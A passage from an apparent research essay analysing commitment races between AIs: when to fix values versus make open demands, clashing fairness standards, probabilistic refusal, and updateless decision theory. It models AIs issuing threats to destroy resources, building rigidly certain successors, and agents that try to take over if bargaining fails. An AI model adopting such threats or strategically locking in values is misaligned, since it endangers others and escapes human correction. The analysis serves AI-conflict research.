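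The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If the first to commit got 0.6 and the other 0.4, the AI should wait even if it were sure to come second, because 0.4 used well is worth more than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The threshold rises if the rival would do some good with its share. If each unit the rival held were worth 0.3 as much as a well-used unit, the threshold would be 0.76. If each were worth half as much, the AI should always wait.

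Higher confidence, by contrast, favors fixing values early. An AI with confidence 0.9 in A should fix its values once r exceeds 0.13. Overconfidence can therefore lead an AI to fix its values when it should wait. Suppose r is 0.3 and the evidence supports only 0.6 confidence in A, but the AI has convinced itself that its confidence should be 0.9. It fixes its values because it thinks doing so is worth 0.72 and waiting is worth 0.62. At the confidence the evidence supports, fixing them is worth only 0.48, which is 0.14 less than waiting.

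The size of r is disputed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* denies any real time pressure, which would make r small and waiting the better choice. But if the rival is an identical AI that is also reflecting, and each has an even chance of finishing first, then r is 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.50, barely more than fixing values. If reflection is right 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.45, so each AI would rather fix its values now while the other is still thinking.

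The model also assumes there is a true theory to find. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* warns that people may lock in values by accident because they never considered that reflection might have no single endpoint. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that neither theory is true and both uses of the resources are equally good. Fixing its values is then worth 0.64, and the threshold for waiting falls to about 0.27.

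### Demanding a share and deciding later

So far the AI has had to decide how much to demand and how to use it at the same time. It could instead make an open demand, committing now to demand 0.8 and deciding later how to use it. This is worth 0.8 if its reflection is perfect, and 0.72 if its reflection is right 90 per cent of the time.

| What the AI does | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
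| Demands 0.8 and fixes its values on A | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reflects first (always right) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Reflects first (right 90% of the time) | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Demands 0.8, reflects later (always right) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Demands 0.8, reflects later (right 90% of the time) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

An open demand is better than both of the other options. Even an AI that expected to learn nothing from reflection would do no worse by making an open demand, because it could still spend the whole 0.8 on A and get 0.48.

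The race over shares remains, and so does the danger that the AIs will commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Because neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the other has too.

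To include crashes in the model, let c be the chance that the rival has already made an incompatible demand without the AI knowing, and suppose a crash leaves both with nothing. With perfect reflection, an open demand is then worth 0.8 × (1 − c). This beats waiting as long as c is less than three-quarters of r, so if r is 0.4, the AI should make the demand when c is below 0.3. A crash would also destroy any gains from fixing values, so the risk of one is a reason to hesitate over any demand but doesn't affect whether the AI should fix its values as well.

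In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a similar option for people. He asks how humans, who don't yet know what they want in the long run, could keep up with unaligned AIs (ones whose goals aren't what people intended). He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures about as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. He doesn't think this is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to work with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

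An agreement on shares could also leave open how those shares are used. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals have to be made before serious reflection because they depend on shared uncertainty.

### Published arguments for the link

The most direct published link between commitment races and unsettled values is a short comment under Christiano's post. Wei Dai (2019), in *(Logical) Time is of the essence*, suggested that doing well might require making very important decisions quickly. If so, people couldn't safely put those decisions off while they raced unaligned AI for resources. He cited Kokotajlo's post as part of the background. In another comment, he gave this as an example of how people could gain flexible influence and still miss most of what they really want.

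"Quickly" here means roughly "after little computation", because an agent that thinks further might discover commitments it would have to yield to.

Lukas Finnveden replied that computation probably matters only when it teaches an agent something relevant to acausal bargaining, in which agents can't communicate and have to rely on reasoning about each other. Designing better cooling systems for computers teaches an agent almost nothing about how to bargain with distant civilisations. The agent could therefore put off decisions about those civilisations for as long as it liked, provided it learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

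Moral reflection may not be as harmless as research on cooling systems, because an AI that worked out which moral views thoughtful agents tend to reach might also learn something about what its rivals will demand. But even if Dai is right, the AI may only need to decide early how to bargain. His comment doesn't show that it would also have to decide early what is right.

Beyond this exchange, the published case is thin. Kokotajlo's original post doesn't discuss moral uncertainty. Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) collects work on the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out what matters before doing anything irreversible. It lists commitment races under decision theory, among topics that aren't directly part of establishing such a period, and its only reading on them is Kokotajlo's post. Extending the argument from a race over shares to a race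 over values therefore takes a good deal of inference.

### What would make fixing values necessary

If an open demand gets the AI as large a share as a demand backed by fixed values, the AI has no reason to fix them. The argument for fixing values therefore needs a further premise to explain why an AI with open values would get a much smaller share. Fixing values on A is worth 0.48, so the AI should keep its values open unless doing so would cut its share from 0.8 to below 0.48. If reflection is right 90 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 0.53.

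The two sides may be bargaining over how resources are used as well as how they are divided. Christiano points out that powerful agents might not each run their own part of the universe independently, because they may care what the others do with theirs. In another of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents negotiate over what values to give a successor, and each will try to take over if they fail to agree.

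Suppose the rival hates what theory B recommends. It would concede 0.8 to an AI that had ruled B out, but only 0.4 to one that might still act on B. Keeping its values open is then worth at most 0.4 to the AI, and it does better by fixing them on A. If the rival would instead concede 0.5 to an AI that might still act on B, the AI should keep its values open, provided its reflection is reliable enough.

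According to the sources, bargains over uses could happen, but the claim that these would push an uncertain AI to fix its values is an inference. Often the AI would only need to promise not to do the particular thing its rival abhors, and it could go on reflecting about everything else. If that thing is all that B recommends, though, the AI gives up as much by promising as it would by fixing its values on A, because it could still come to believe B but could never act on it. This seems to be the strongest argument for fixing values, because it would still apply if the AI found a better way to lock in its demand.

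A second argument is that fixed values are easier for others to predict and work with. Christiano suggests that AIs whose values are easy to state formally might combine forces by agreeing on an explicit compromise between those values. In his example, unaligned AIs control 1 per cent of resources and form a very efficient coalition, while the humans, who want to keep their options open, can't form 99 more coalitions to match it. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, also by Dai, raises a related problem about merging, in which AIs jointly build a successor. If humans can shut down or alter an AI and its successors, that AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that humans can't shut down or alter.

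Both writers treat openness as a possible handicap, but the idea that an AI would fix its values to remove it is again an inference. Christiano doesn't expect the handicap to be a big problem. Undecided people can divide up what a coalition produces and negotiate later over how to use it, or they can hold a lottery for control and use the time before the draw to become wiser.

In a commitment race, the rival mainly needs to predict whether the AI will hold out for 0.8, which it can do without knowing what the AI will spend it on. Being predictable can also put off potential allies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), a forum post about people with absolute certainty in violent ideologies, argues that their intolerance makes it hard for them to build broad coalitions, though it notes that Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years.

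The argument from threats is more worrying. Like a demand, a threat is less credible if reflection might change the AI's mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar problem. To avoid conflict, two AIs could each demand 60 per cent but agree in advance to drop the demand if they discover that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each AI might expect its rival to exploit this escape clause by demanding a lot, and so stick with an unconditional commitment instead.

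That example is about backing down in response to a rival. Extending it to changing one's mind about ethics is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose the AI threatens to destroy the resources unless it gets 0.8, and carrying out the threat would be wrong according to theory B. The rival gets 0.2 if it gives in. If it holds out, it gets 0.8 if the AI backs down and nothing if the AI goes ahead. The rival should therefore hold out if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the AI will back down. If the AI will reflect before acting, and the rival agrees that there is a 40 per cent chance that the AI will settle on B, the threat fails.

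Fixing its values on A would make the threat work. A device that carried out the threat automatically, however the AI's views had changed, would also work, and it would leave the AI free to decide what to do with its share. Either way, the AI would be binding itself to do something it thinks is 40 per cent likely to be wrong, a moral problem that the model ignores. Some AIs might refuse to make such threats and would have to accept whatever share they could get without them.

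Values can also affect who is able to make a threat. Christiano imagines a world in which 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, and the other 99 per cent have no way to copy the strategy. He has no strong view on how serious this problem is. An AI that gives some weight to a theory on which the destruction would be terrible may be in the same position as the 99 per cent. It could escape that position by no longer giving the theory any weight, but few people would want to build an AI that did this.

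Finally, an AI might have no way to commit except by changing its own goals or a successor's. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changes to an agent's values, or to how it makes decisions, as commitments, but it doesn't say they are the only kind. Its first example of a credible commitment is an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can inspect, which needn't change the AI's own values.

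The same agenda discusses surrogate goals, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten something it doesn't really mind losing. According to the agenda, the agent doesn't need to change its preferences broadly to do this, although it sounds like a clear case of changing one's values for strategic reasons. The agent can instead adopt a policy of giving in to threats against the surrogate as readily as it would have given in to the original threats.

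Some AIs may still lack these alternatives. If an AI's behaviour comes from a single trained network, there may be no separate part of it that holds the demand, and training it to stand firm might also change what it cares about. The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model had a similar problem, because they could adjust only their managers' pay. This premise is only an inference, and it would stop being true once someone found a way to lock in a demand separately, but early AIs might have to bargain before then.

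### Building a more certain successor

An AI that can't easily rewrite itself might find it simpler to build a successor with its values already fixed. Suppose the AI in the model builds a successor that is certain of A, demands 0.8 and can never change its mind. The AI values this plan at 0.48, but the successor would value it at 0.8 because it is certain that A is true. The successor would therefore see no point in reflecting and would never regret that no one had reflected before its values were fixed.

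The successor's certainty would be no evidence for A, because its builder chose that certainty for strategic reasons. An AI or a person who met the successor years later, without knowing its history, might mistake it for an agent that had thought hard about ethics and reached a firm conclusion.

The builder would do better with a successor that was firm about its share but undecided about how to use it, if the builder knew how to make one and the rival didn't care how the share was used. The successors in the 60 per cent example are firm about a share, and they don't need to be certain about ethics there. But the builder would have to tell an undecided successor how to reflect, including which arguments to trust and when to stop, and a mistake in those instructions could last as long as a mistake about A.

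In his reply to Dai, Finnveden suggested a very different successor. An AI built for a period of intense competition could refuse to bargain with other worlds and commit in advance to handing over to a "naive" AI that had learned nothing from the competition. For acausal bargaining, it would be as if the competition had never happened. He was speculating, and he wasn't sure that learning from the competition would be bad. The plan would do little about a rival on Earth, because if the rival had already taken 0.8 of the resources, the naive AI would start with 0.2.

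Competition could also put the more confident agents in charge without anyone planning it. When r is 0.3, an AI with confidence 0.6 in its favourite theory should wait, while one with confidence 0.9 should fix its values if it can't make an open demand. If many such AIs compete and the first to commit get most of the resources, those resources go to AIs that were confident from the start, whether or not they had good reason to be.

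Human fanatics are a rough parallel. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that Hitler, Lenin and Mao were already dogmatically certain long before they took power, and it lists the lock-in of such people's values as a threat to any long reflection. It also gives reasons to expect fanatics to lose in the end. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and ISIS wasted resources defending an unimportant town because a prophecy named it the site of the final battle.

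But the post adds that some fanatical regimes allowed open-minded thinking in the fields that mattered most for gaining power. An AI with fixed moral values might find this much easier than a dictator does. It could refuse to reconsider whether hens matter while staying open-minded about physics, so it might avoid the harm that human fanatics suffer from their certainty.

DiGiovanni worries that people might also make bad decisions about commitment races and lock them into early AIs, for instance by training an AI to follow a single policy on fairness with no other safeguards. He doubts that people can leave the whole problem to the AIs, because AIs that are good at other kinds of problems may not be good at this one. At minimum, he suggests instructing AIs to be cautious when they think they must make such decisions without consulting humans, and making sure that the humans know enough to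 be worth consulting.

Kokotajlo once decided too early himself. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that decision, though an early AI might have one.

Rules meant to protect an AI's values can also cause trouble. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal that might make later conflicts less destructive. The Center suggests that the developers could add an exception for surrogate goals that applies only when the AI cannot reach a human.

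## Two AIs that commit to different standards of fairness

An AI that commits to accepting only fair deals has to settle what counts as fair, which is a moral question, whereas an AI that demands 0.8 of some resources can decide later what to do with them. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war, although neither was trying to take more than it thought fair.

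### The two standards

In both solutions, each side's gain is how much better it does with a deal than without one. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of computing time and get nothing if they can't agree. Utility is a number for how much each AI values an outcome. A's utility equals its share, x. B's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x), so B values a quarter of the unit half as much as the whole.

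The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). As x grows, A's utility rises at a proportional rate of 1/x and B's falls at a proportional rate of 1/(2(1 − x)). The product peaks where the two rates are equal, at x = 2/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both AIs the same fraction of the most they could get, which is a utility of 1 for each, so their utilities must be equal. That requires x = √(1 − x), or x² + x = 1, which gives x ≈ 0.618.

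| Standard | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their claims total 1.049 units. Both get nothing, even though they disagree over only 5 per cent of the unit. If each also punishes the other, as in Kokotajlo's example, they do even worse.

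Neither standard is obviously mistaken, and *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out the properties that recommend each. Both standards treat the two sides impartially, and neither depends on the units used to measure utility. The Nash solution also stays the same when irrelevant options are removed. If A had no use for more than 0.7 of the unit, the Nash solution would still give it 2/3, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would cut its share from 0.618 to about 0.50. The cut would happen because the most A could gain would have fallen, even though nobody was proposing to give it more than 0.7.

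The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is attractive for a different reason: a side never loses when its own opportunities improve. Suppose each side could get at most 1, and the best compromise gives them 0.75 each. Then a new deal becomes available that gives the first side 1 and the second 0.7. A lottery between this deal and the second side's favourite outcome could now give the second side 0.775 while the first still got 0.75. Under the Nash solution, the sides take the new deal outright, so the second side drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each about 0.77.

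An AI might well prefer the Nash solution until it came across the second example and began to doubt it. Kokotajlo's AIs can't act on such doubts because they have already committed.

### Agents that accept more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, with the same or different standards of fairness, and then had them play together. In one repeated game, two agents earn 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent that cares about the total prefers the first option, and an agent that dislikes inequality prefers the second. Agents with the same standard cooperated fairly well, but agents with different standards did much worse. In another game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents punished behaviour that was fair by the other's standard because they mistook it for cheating.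 This is close to what happens to Kokotajlo's AIs, but on a very small scale.

The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable standards. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own list before considering punishment. Cooperation broke down only when the two lists had no standard in common.

The disadvantage of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts two standards will end up using whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. If A accepts both standards and B accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky, A gets 0.618 instead of 0.667. So A has a strategic reason to stop accepting Kalai-Smorodinsky, whatever it thinks of the arguments. This puts pressure directly on A's moral view, which did not have to happen when the agents were racing only to claim a share.

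The pressure is weak in this example, though, because the two standards are so close that A would gain little by ruling one out and could lose much more. By the same threshold as in Chicken, A should insist only if the chance that B has already made an incompatible commitment is below 0.049 divided by 0.667, or about 7 per cent.

Moral uncertainty doesn't protect A from a clash with B unless it also makes A flexible. Suppose A has 60 per cent confidence in the Nash standard and 40 per cent in Kalai-Smorodinsky, and commits to the average of the two shares weighted by its confidence, which is 0.647. A still clashes with B. To avoid the clash, A would have to accept a share as low as 0.618, which means acting on a standard it thinks is probably wrong.

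### Refusing just often enough

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, considers a responder who thinks $5 each is fair. Refusing every lower offer would be a bad policy, because two players who disagreed by one cent about what was fair would get nothing. Accepting every lower offer would also be bad, because a proposer who knew this would offer very little.

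He suggests refusing unfair offers just often enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, or about 83 per cent. On average, the proposer then gets just under $5, slightly less than from a fair offer, and the responder gets about $3.33. The responder accepts lower offers less often, so that the proposer's average falls a little further as the offer drops.

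The same policy would save most of the value that A and B lose by clashing. Suppose A proposes to keep 2/3. B thinks that A's fair share is 0.618, so it accepts with a probability slightly below 0.618/0.667, or about 93 per cent. A gets just under 0.618 on average, slightly less than if it had asked for 0.618. The two AIs fail to agree about 7 per cent of the time, instead of always.

If everyone followed this policy, an agent would gain nothing by adopting a standard of fairness for its own advantage. A would then lose its strategic reason to rule out Kalai-Smorodinsky, and could decide between the standards on their merits. An honest mistake about fairness would also do much less harm.

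But once A has made its demand, refusing lowers B's utility. B would get 0.577 by always accepting the demand, and it gets 0.535 on average by following the policy. The policy won't deter A if A doubts that B will refuse. And if A locked in its demand before hearing of the policy, B can no longer change the demand by refusing. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about this idea, similarly objects that whoever commits first still has the advantage.

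The post also describes an attempt to use the policy at work. Its author told his boss that he would certainly stay at the company if he got the top rating, but that there was only a 90 per cent chance he would stay if he got an average one. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered a way to verify the random choice, but the company thought it unnecessary. Two AIs with more at stake would probably want a way to verify each other's random choices.

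Yudkowsky notes that no one has derived the policy from a general theory of rational choice. People's behaviour only partly matches it. In one set of results he reports, responders accepted $5 offers 96 per cent of the time, $4 offers 79 per cent and $3 offers 45 per cent. Proposers therefore earned an average of $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3. The slight loss from offering $4 fits the policy, but people punish large departures from an even split far more harshly than it requires.

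### Destroying part of the disputed share

Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, describes a version without randomness. An agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would have from the fair deal. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. A would get 0.618, B would get 0.333, and 0.049 would go to waste.

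Armstrong's rule wastes very little, but it doesn't discourage greed, because A's standard determines only B's share and A can therefore claim more without losing anything. Yudkowsky worried that if a few agents would accept unfair terms, everyone else would raise their claims to exploit them, and would then destroy a lot of value when they met each other.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a rule that penalizes excessive claims. Each side commits to a share of a pie before looking at the other's commitment. If the claims overlap, each side destroys whatever the other has beyond the share left for it. Each side then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51 per cent, the first step leaves each with 49. Each is now two points short, so each destroys another point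 of the other's share. This widens both shortfalls and triggers further destruction, until the shares settle at 47 per cent each.

In general, each side receives its claim minus twice the overlap. The claims of A and B overlap by 0.049, so under this rule A receives 0.569 and B receives 0.285.

| How A and B handle the clash | A's average share | B's average share |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 0 | 0 |
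| B gives way | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| B refuses about 7% of the time | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| Each gets what the other thinks fair | 0.618 | 0.333 |
| Each destroys part of the other's share | 0.569 | 0.285 |

The rule works only for small overlaps. If both sides claimed two-thirds of the pie, there would be nothing left. According to the post, superintelligent agents will probably predict each other's claims well enough to avoid this. The rule also assumes that both sides punish in the same measured way. If B punished every excessive claim with war, A's moderation wouldn't prevent war, so the AIs would still need to agree on something in advance.

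The exception for drivers who commit without knowing about the rule, which the author later identified as a possibly fatal flaw, is a problem here too. If A makes that exception, an agent that thoughtlessly commits to demanding 90 per cent of the pie may get it, and there is no longer any reason to expect overlaps to be small. The author fell back on the narrower claim that the rule can keep the dispute from becoming a disaster if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly.

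One reply is that refusing a rigid agent's demand punishes whoever decided to make it rigid. Yudkowsky takes a similar view. If a robot was programmed to reject anything less than $9, and he thought someone had designed it that way, he would offer it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time. He wouldn't refuse a field's harvest because the field yielded an unfair amount. The post's author thought this reply might be better than his own account, but he was less sure that it led to fair outcomes. The reply works only if the designer could roughly foresee the refusal, and a designer acting in haste may not have thought that far ahead.

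### Would very capable agents agree on what is fair?

None of these rules would be needed if highly capable agents all arrived at the same standard. The best argument for expecting this is that, under Yudkowsky's policy, an agent can't do better by claiming more or less than others think fair. A shared idea of fairness would then be a natural focal point, an outcome that each side chooses because it expects the other to choose it. Yudkowsky thinks rational agents who understand each other are more likely to coordinate in some stable way like this than to fight over who committed first.

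A mathematical result also favours one standard, the Nash solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that rational agents who take turns making offers converge on it. The usual version of the result assumes that the agents are equally patient and that little time passes between offers. If A and B bargained this way, they would settle on 2/3 for A without having to agree about ethics. But the result applies to agents that are free to make and accept offers when they start bargaining. B has already committed to refusing anything below 0.382, so it can't accept that deal.

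Martín Soto, who writes on decision theory, doubts that intelligence will solve the problem. He thinks it is usually reasonable to expect a superintelligence to manage tasks that seem impossible to people, provided the difficulty of those tasks is fixed. As an AI improves at Go, it finds it easier to beat a human but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against the copy, because each side also gets better at finding ways to take a slightly larger share. The ability to cooperate might grow faster, but he points out that this is a further assumption.

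In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, whereas A and B both lose from a clash and would both welcome a way to avoid it. This gives some reason to expect cooperation to improve faster. But A and B would still have to choose between 0.667 and 0.618, and their interests are opposed on that question. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* similarly argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could still have failed to prevent the Cuban missile crisis. When several solutions would benefit both sides, picking the same one as the other side is largely separate from bargaining skill.

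Soto also questions whether others would share the intuition behind Yudkowsky's policy. An agent that refuses to reward stubbornness is applying a higher-level idea of fairness. B could instead punish A according to how far A's standard was from its own, which would give A a reason to adopt Kalai-Smorodinsky. A could do the same to B, and they would again be in conflict over which standard to use. Which policy looks best depends on what each agent believes about the others before it meets them, and these beliefs may be very different for agents with different origins.

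DiGiovanni likewise sees no strong reason to expect AIs to converge on procedures similar enough to make their demands compatible. His *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) therefore does not assume that they will, or that they will converge on one decision theory. He is drawn to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave each at least as well off, partly because they do not require a shared standard.

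Experiments with language models give the doubters some support. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had six models haggle over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. A price of 50 would have split the gain evenly, but the models didn't converge on a common way of bargaining. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get the better deal in both roles. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had similar scores on general benchmarks but bargained quite differently. Much stronger models have since appeared, so this is weak evidence about what very capable agents would do.

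Models do sometimes settle on an equal split, but it can be a poor one. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, they missed a better joint outcome because their projects needed different amounts. They seem to have used equality as a shortcut instead of finding out what the other needed. A and B could also avoid a clash by each taking half, but A would then get less than either standard recommends.

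Even if all sufficiently thoughtful agents would eventually agree about fairness, they would get there only by staying open to argument until then. Kokotajlo's AIs committed after only a little thought. An AI that expected agreement would have an extra reason to wait, because by reflecting further it would learn both which standard was right and which one its rivals were likely to hold. But it would need some confidence that its rivals were waiting too, since arguments would no longer sway a rival that had already committed to a different standard.

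## An updateless agent that meets an opponent it had not imagined

Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because neither can revise its commitment when it learns of a standard of fairness it had never considered. An AI that revised its commitments whenever it learned something would avoid the war, but its rivals could exploit it. Researchers looking for a middle ground have studied updateless agents, which follow the plan that looked best before they learned what situation they were in.

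### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example is the counterfactual mugging. A stranger who predicts people very well tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks Alice for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000 only if he predicts she would have paid after heads. Alice knows all this, and the coin lands heads.

Paying now would lose her $100. But before the toss, a commitment to pay would have been worth $450 to her, because she had an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $100. An agent that updates (revises its probabilities as it learns, then does whatever looks best) refuses to pay, so it would have got nothing if the coin had landed tails. An updateless agent pays because it still judges plans by its prior, the probabilities it started with, which give tails a 50 per cent chance. With these sums, paying is the better plan as long as the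 stranger predicts correctly more than 55 per cent of the time.

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Adopting this one rule settles whether Alice will pay muggers, give in to blackmail or swerve for a driver who has thrown out his steering wheel. If ten yes-or-no facts matter to her choices, her plan covers all 1,024 combinations. The whole plan depends on the beliefs she has when she adopts the rule. A commitment race would push an AI to adopt the rule early, when its beliefs are likely to be poor.

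### Facts that agents learn by thinking

If agents were ignorant only of empirical facts, such as how a coin landed, updatelessness might end the race. Alice would have no reason to hurry, because whatever she saw later, she would act as if she had committed at the start. But Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, points out that the race extends into "logical time", roughly the order in which agents work things out. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Dai originated.)

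Suppose the stranger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. He asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $1,000 if it is odd and he predicts that Alice would have paid. Before she calculates the digit, she gives each case a 50 per cent chance and wants to commit to paying. Once she has calculated that it is even, she would rather refuse. Calculating the digit has the same effect as seeing the coin, even though she has observed nothing new about the world.

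A rival's choice can be like the digit, so Ana and Ben each had a reason to commit before thinking much about the other. Kokotajlo points out that no real agent knows all the implications of what it knows, so each must decide how long to think about game theory, and about what various programs will do, before it commits.

Dai says it isn't clear how to make an agent updateless about calculations too, though that is the obvious remedy. An agent must do some calculation to judge plans well, but if it does a lot, it may learn things it would have done better to ignore.

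A commenter on a related post by Soto suggested that agents update on calculations but not on observations, so that none would have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that rivals might not follow this rule. An agent that ignored some of its own calculations might be able to exploit agents that followed it.

There may be no rule that does best against every opponent. A commenter under Dai's post imagines playing Chicken against a rock that always goes straight. Any sensible agent swerves. Two copies of an ideal agent would have to treat each other alike, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, and with the payoffs used earlier each would average −0.5. The rock gets 0 against the ideal agent, which is more than a copy of that agent would average.

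### The predictor who always dares

Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. This differs from ordinary uncertainty because the agent had never considered the possibility, even as an unlikely one, much like someone who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game.

Their example is the version of Chicken in which one driver moves first but foresees the other's whole plan. Alice, who moves second, has at first thought only of a normal predictor, who makes the best reply to her plan. She therefore plans to dare whatever he does, and expects him to swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her that he might be a type that dares regardless of her plan.

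Let p be the probability that she is facing this type. As in Ana's calculation, sticking to the plan is worth −10p, and swerving when he dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor will foresee the swerve and dare too. She should therefore swerve if p is more than 1/10.

This p is the probability that Alice should have given the always-daring type at the start, before she saw her opponent dare. Suppose it is 5 per cent. Daring is then worth −0.5 on average and swerving is worth −1, so the updateless plan is to dare. A normal predictor would have foreseen that plan and swerved, so the predictor she faces must be the always-daring type, and she will crash if she follows the plan. An updateless Alice dares anyway, because she chose the plan for its average result, which includes the cases in which a normal predictor would have swerved.

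Macé and colleagues don't say how Alice should choose p. If she gave both types equal probability, p would be 1/2 and she would swerve. They think it slightly more realistic to ask what processes produce such opponents, and how many of those opponents would always dare. These opponents needn't be foolish, since one might have committed itself because of a principle of fairness that Alice had never considered, much as Kokotajlo's AIs did.

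### Closed-minded and open-minded plans

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. This makes the agent consistent over time, but it is a bad policy if the agent's prior left out something important. The policy may also leave the agent without instructions, for example if it is playing a board game and discovers a rule that forbids its planned move.

An open-minded updateless agent asks what prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and uses that prior to redo its original plan. Macé and colleagues describe two versions. The ex-ante optimal version always switches to the plan that is best under the revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. The unexploitable version keeps its old plan if switching would let an opponent exploit it, and otherwise does the same.

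A normal predictor can exploit the ex-ante optimal Alice if she puts p above 1/10. If he swerves, she never thinks of the always-daring type, so she dares and he loses 1. If he dares, she thinks of that type, redoes her plan and swerves, and he loses nothing. He therefore dares only to make her think of the always-daring type, even though he isn't one. She gets −1, whereas the same predictor would have let her have 0 if she had been closed-minded.

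With definite plans like these, Alice can't always act optimally by her improved judgment and also avoid exploitation. She can't tell a normal predictor who is exploiting her from an opponent who always dares, so she must either swerve for both, which rewards the exploitation, or dare against both and crash into the one who always dares. Swerving is the better plan when p is above 1/10, but only daring prevents exploitation.

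Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. If Alice had known about both types from the start, she would have chosen to swerve, accepting that normal predictors would exploit her. Being exploited after thinking of the second type leaves her no worse off than if she had known about it all along. When p is 20 per cent, she loses 2 on average if she refuses to be exploited, whereas she loses 1 if she accepts it.

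They consider only definite plans, and Alice can do better by acting at random, as Yudkowsky's responder does in the ultimatum game. Suppose she dares slightly more than one time in ten when the predictor dares, and he can foresee these odds but not the outcome. A normal predictor would lose slightly more than 1 on average by daring, so he swerves and she gets 0. Against an always-daring predictor, she loses about 1.9 on average. A normal predictor can't exploit this plan, and it is her best one until p reaches about 53 per cent. Above that, she should always swerve, and the two aims conflict again.

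| Alice's average payoff if she… | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| updates on everything | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| is closed-minded | −0.5 | −2 | −6 |
| is open-minded (ex-ante optimal) | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| is open-minded (unexploitable) | −0.5 | −2 | −6 |
| dares just over one time in ten | −0.1 | −0.38 | −1.14 |

One commenter objected that a commitment is less valuable if it can be revised, and that Alice should have been more cautious if she knew her model was imperfect. The authors agreed that she should leave some probability for all her hypotheses being wrong, and that this might prevent some bad commitments. But she would still have to decide what to do once a specific possibility came to mind.

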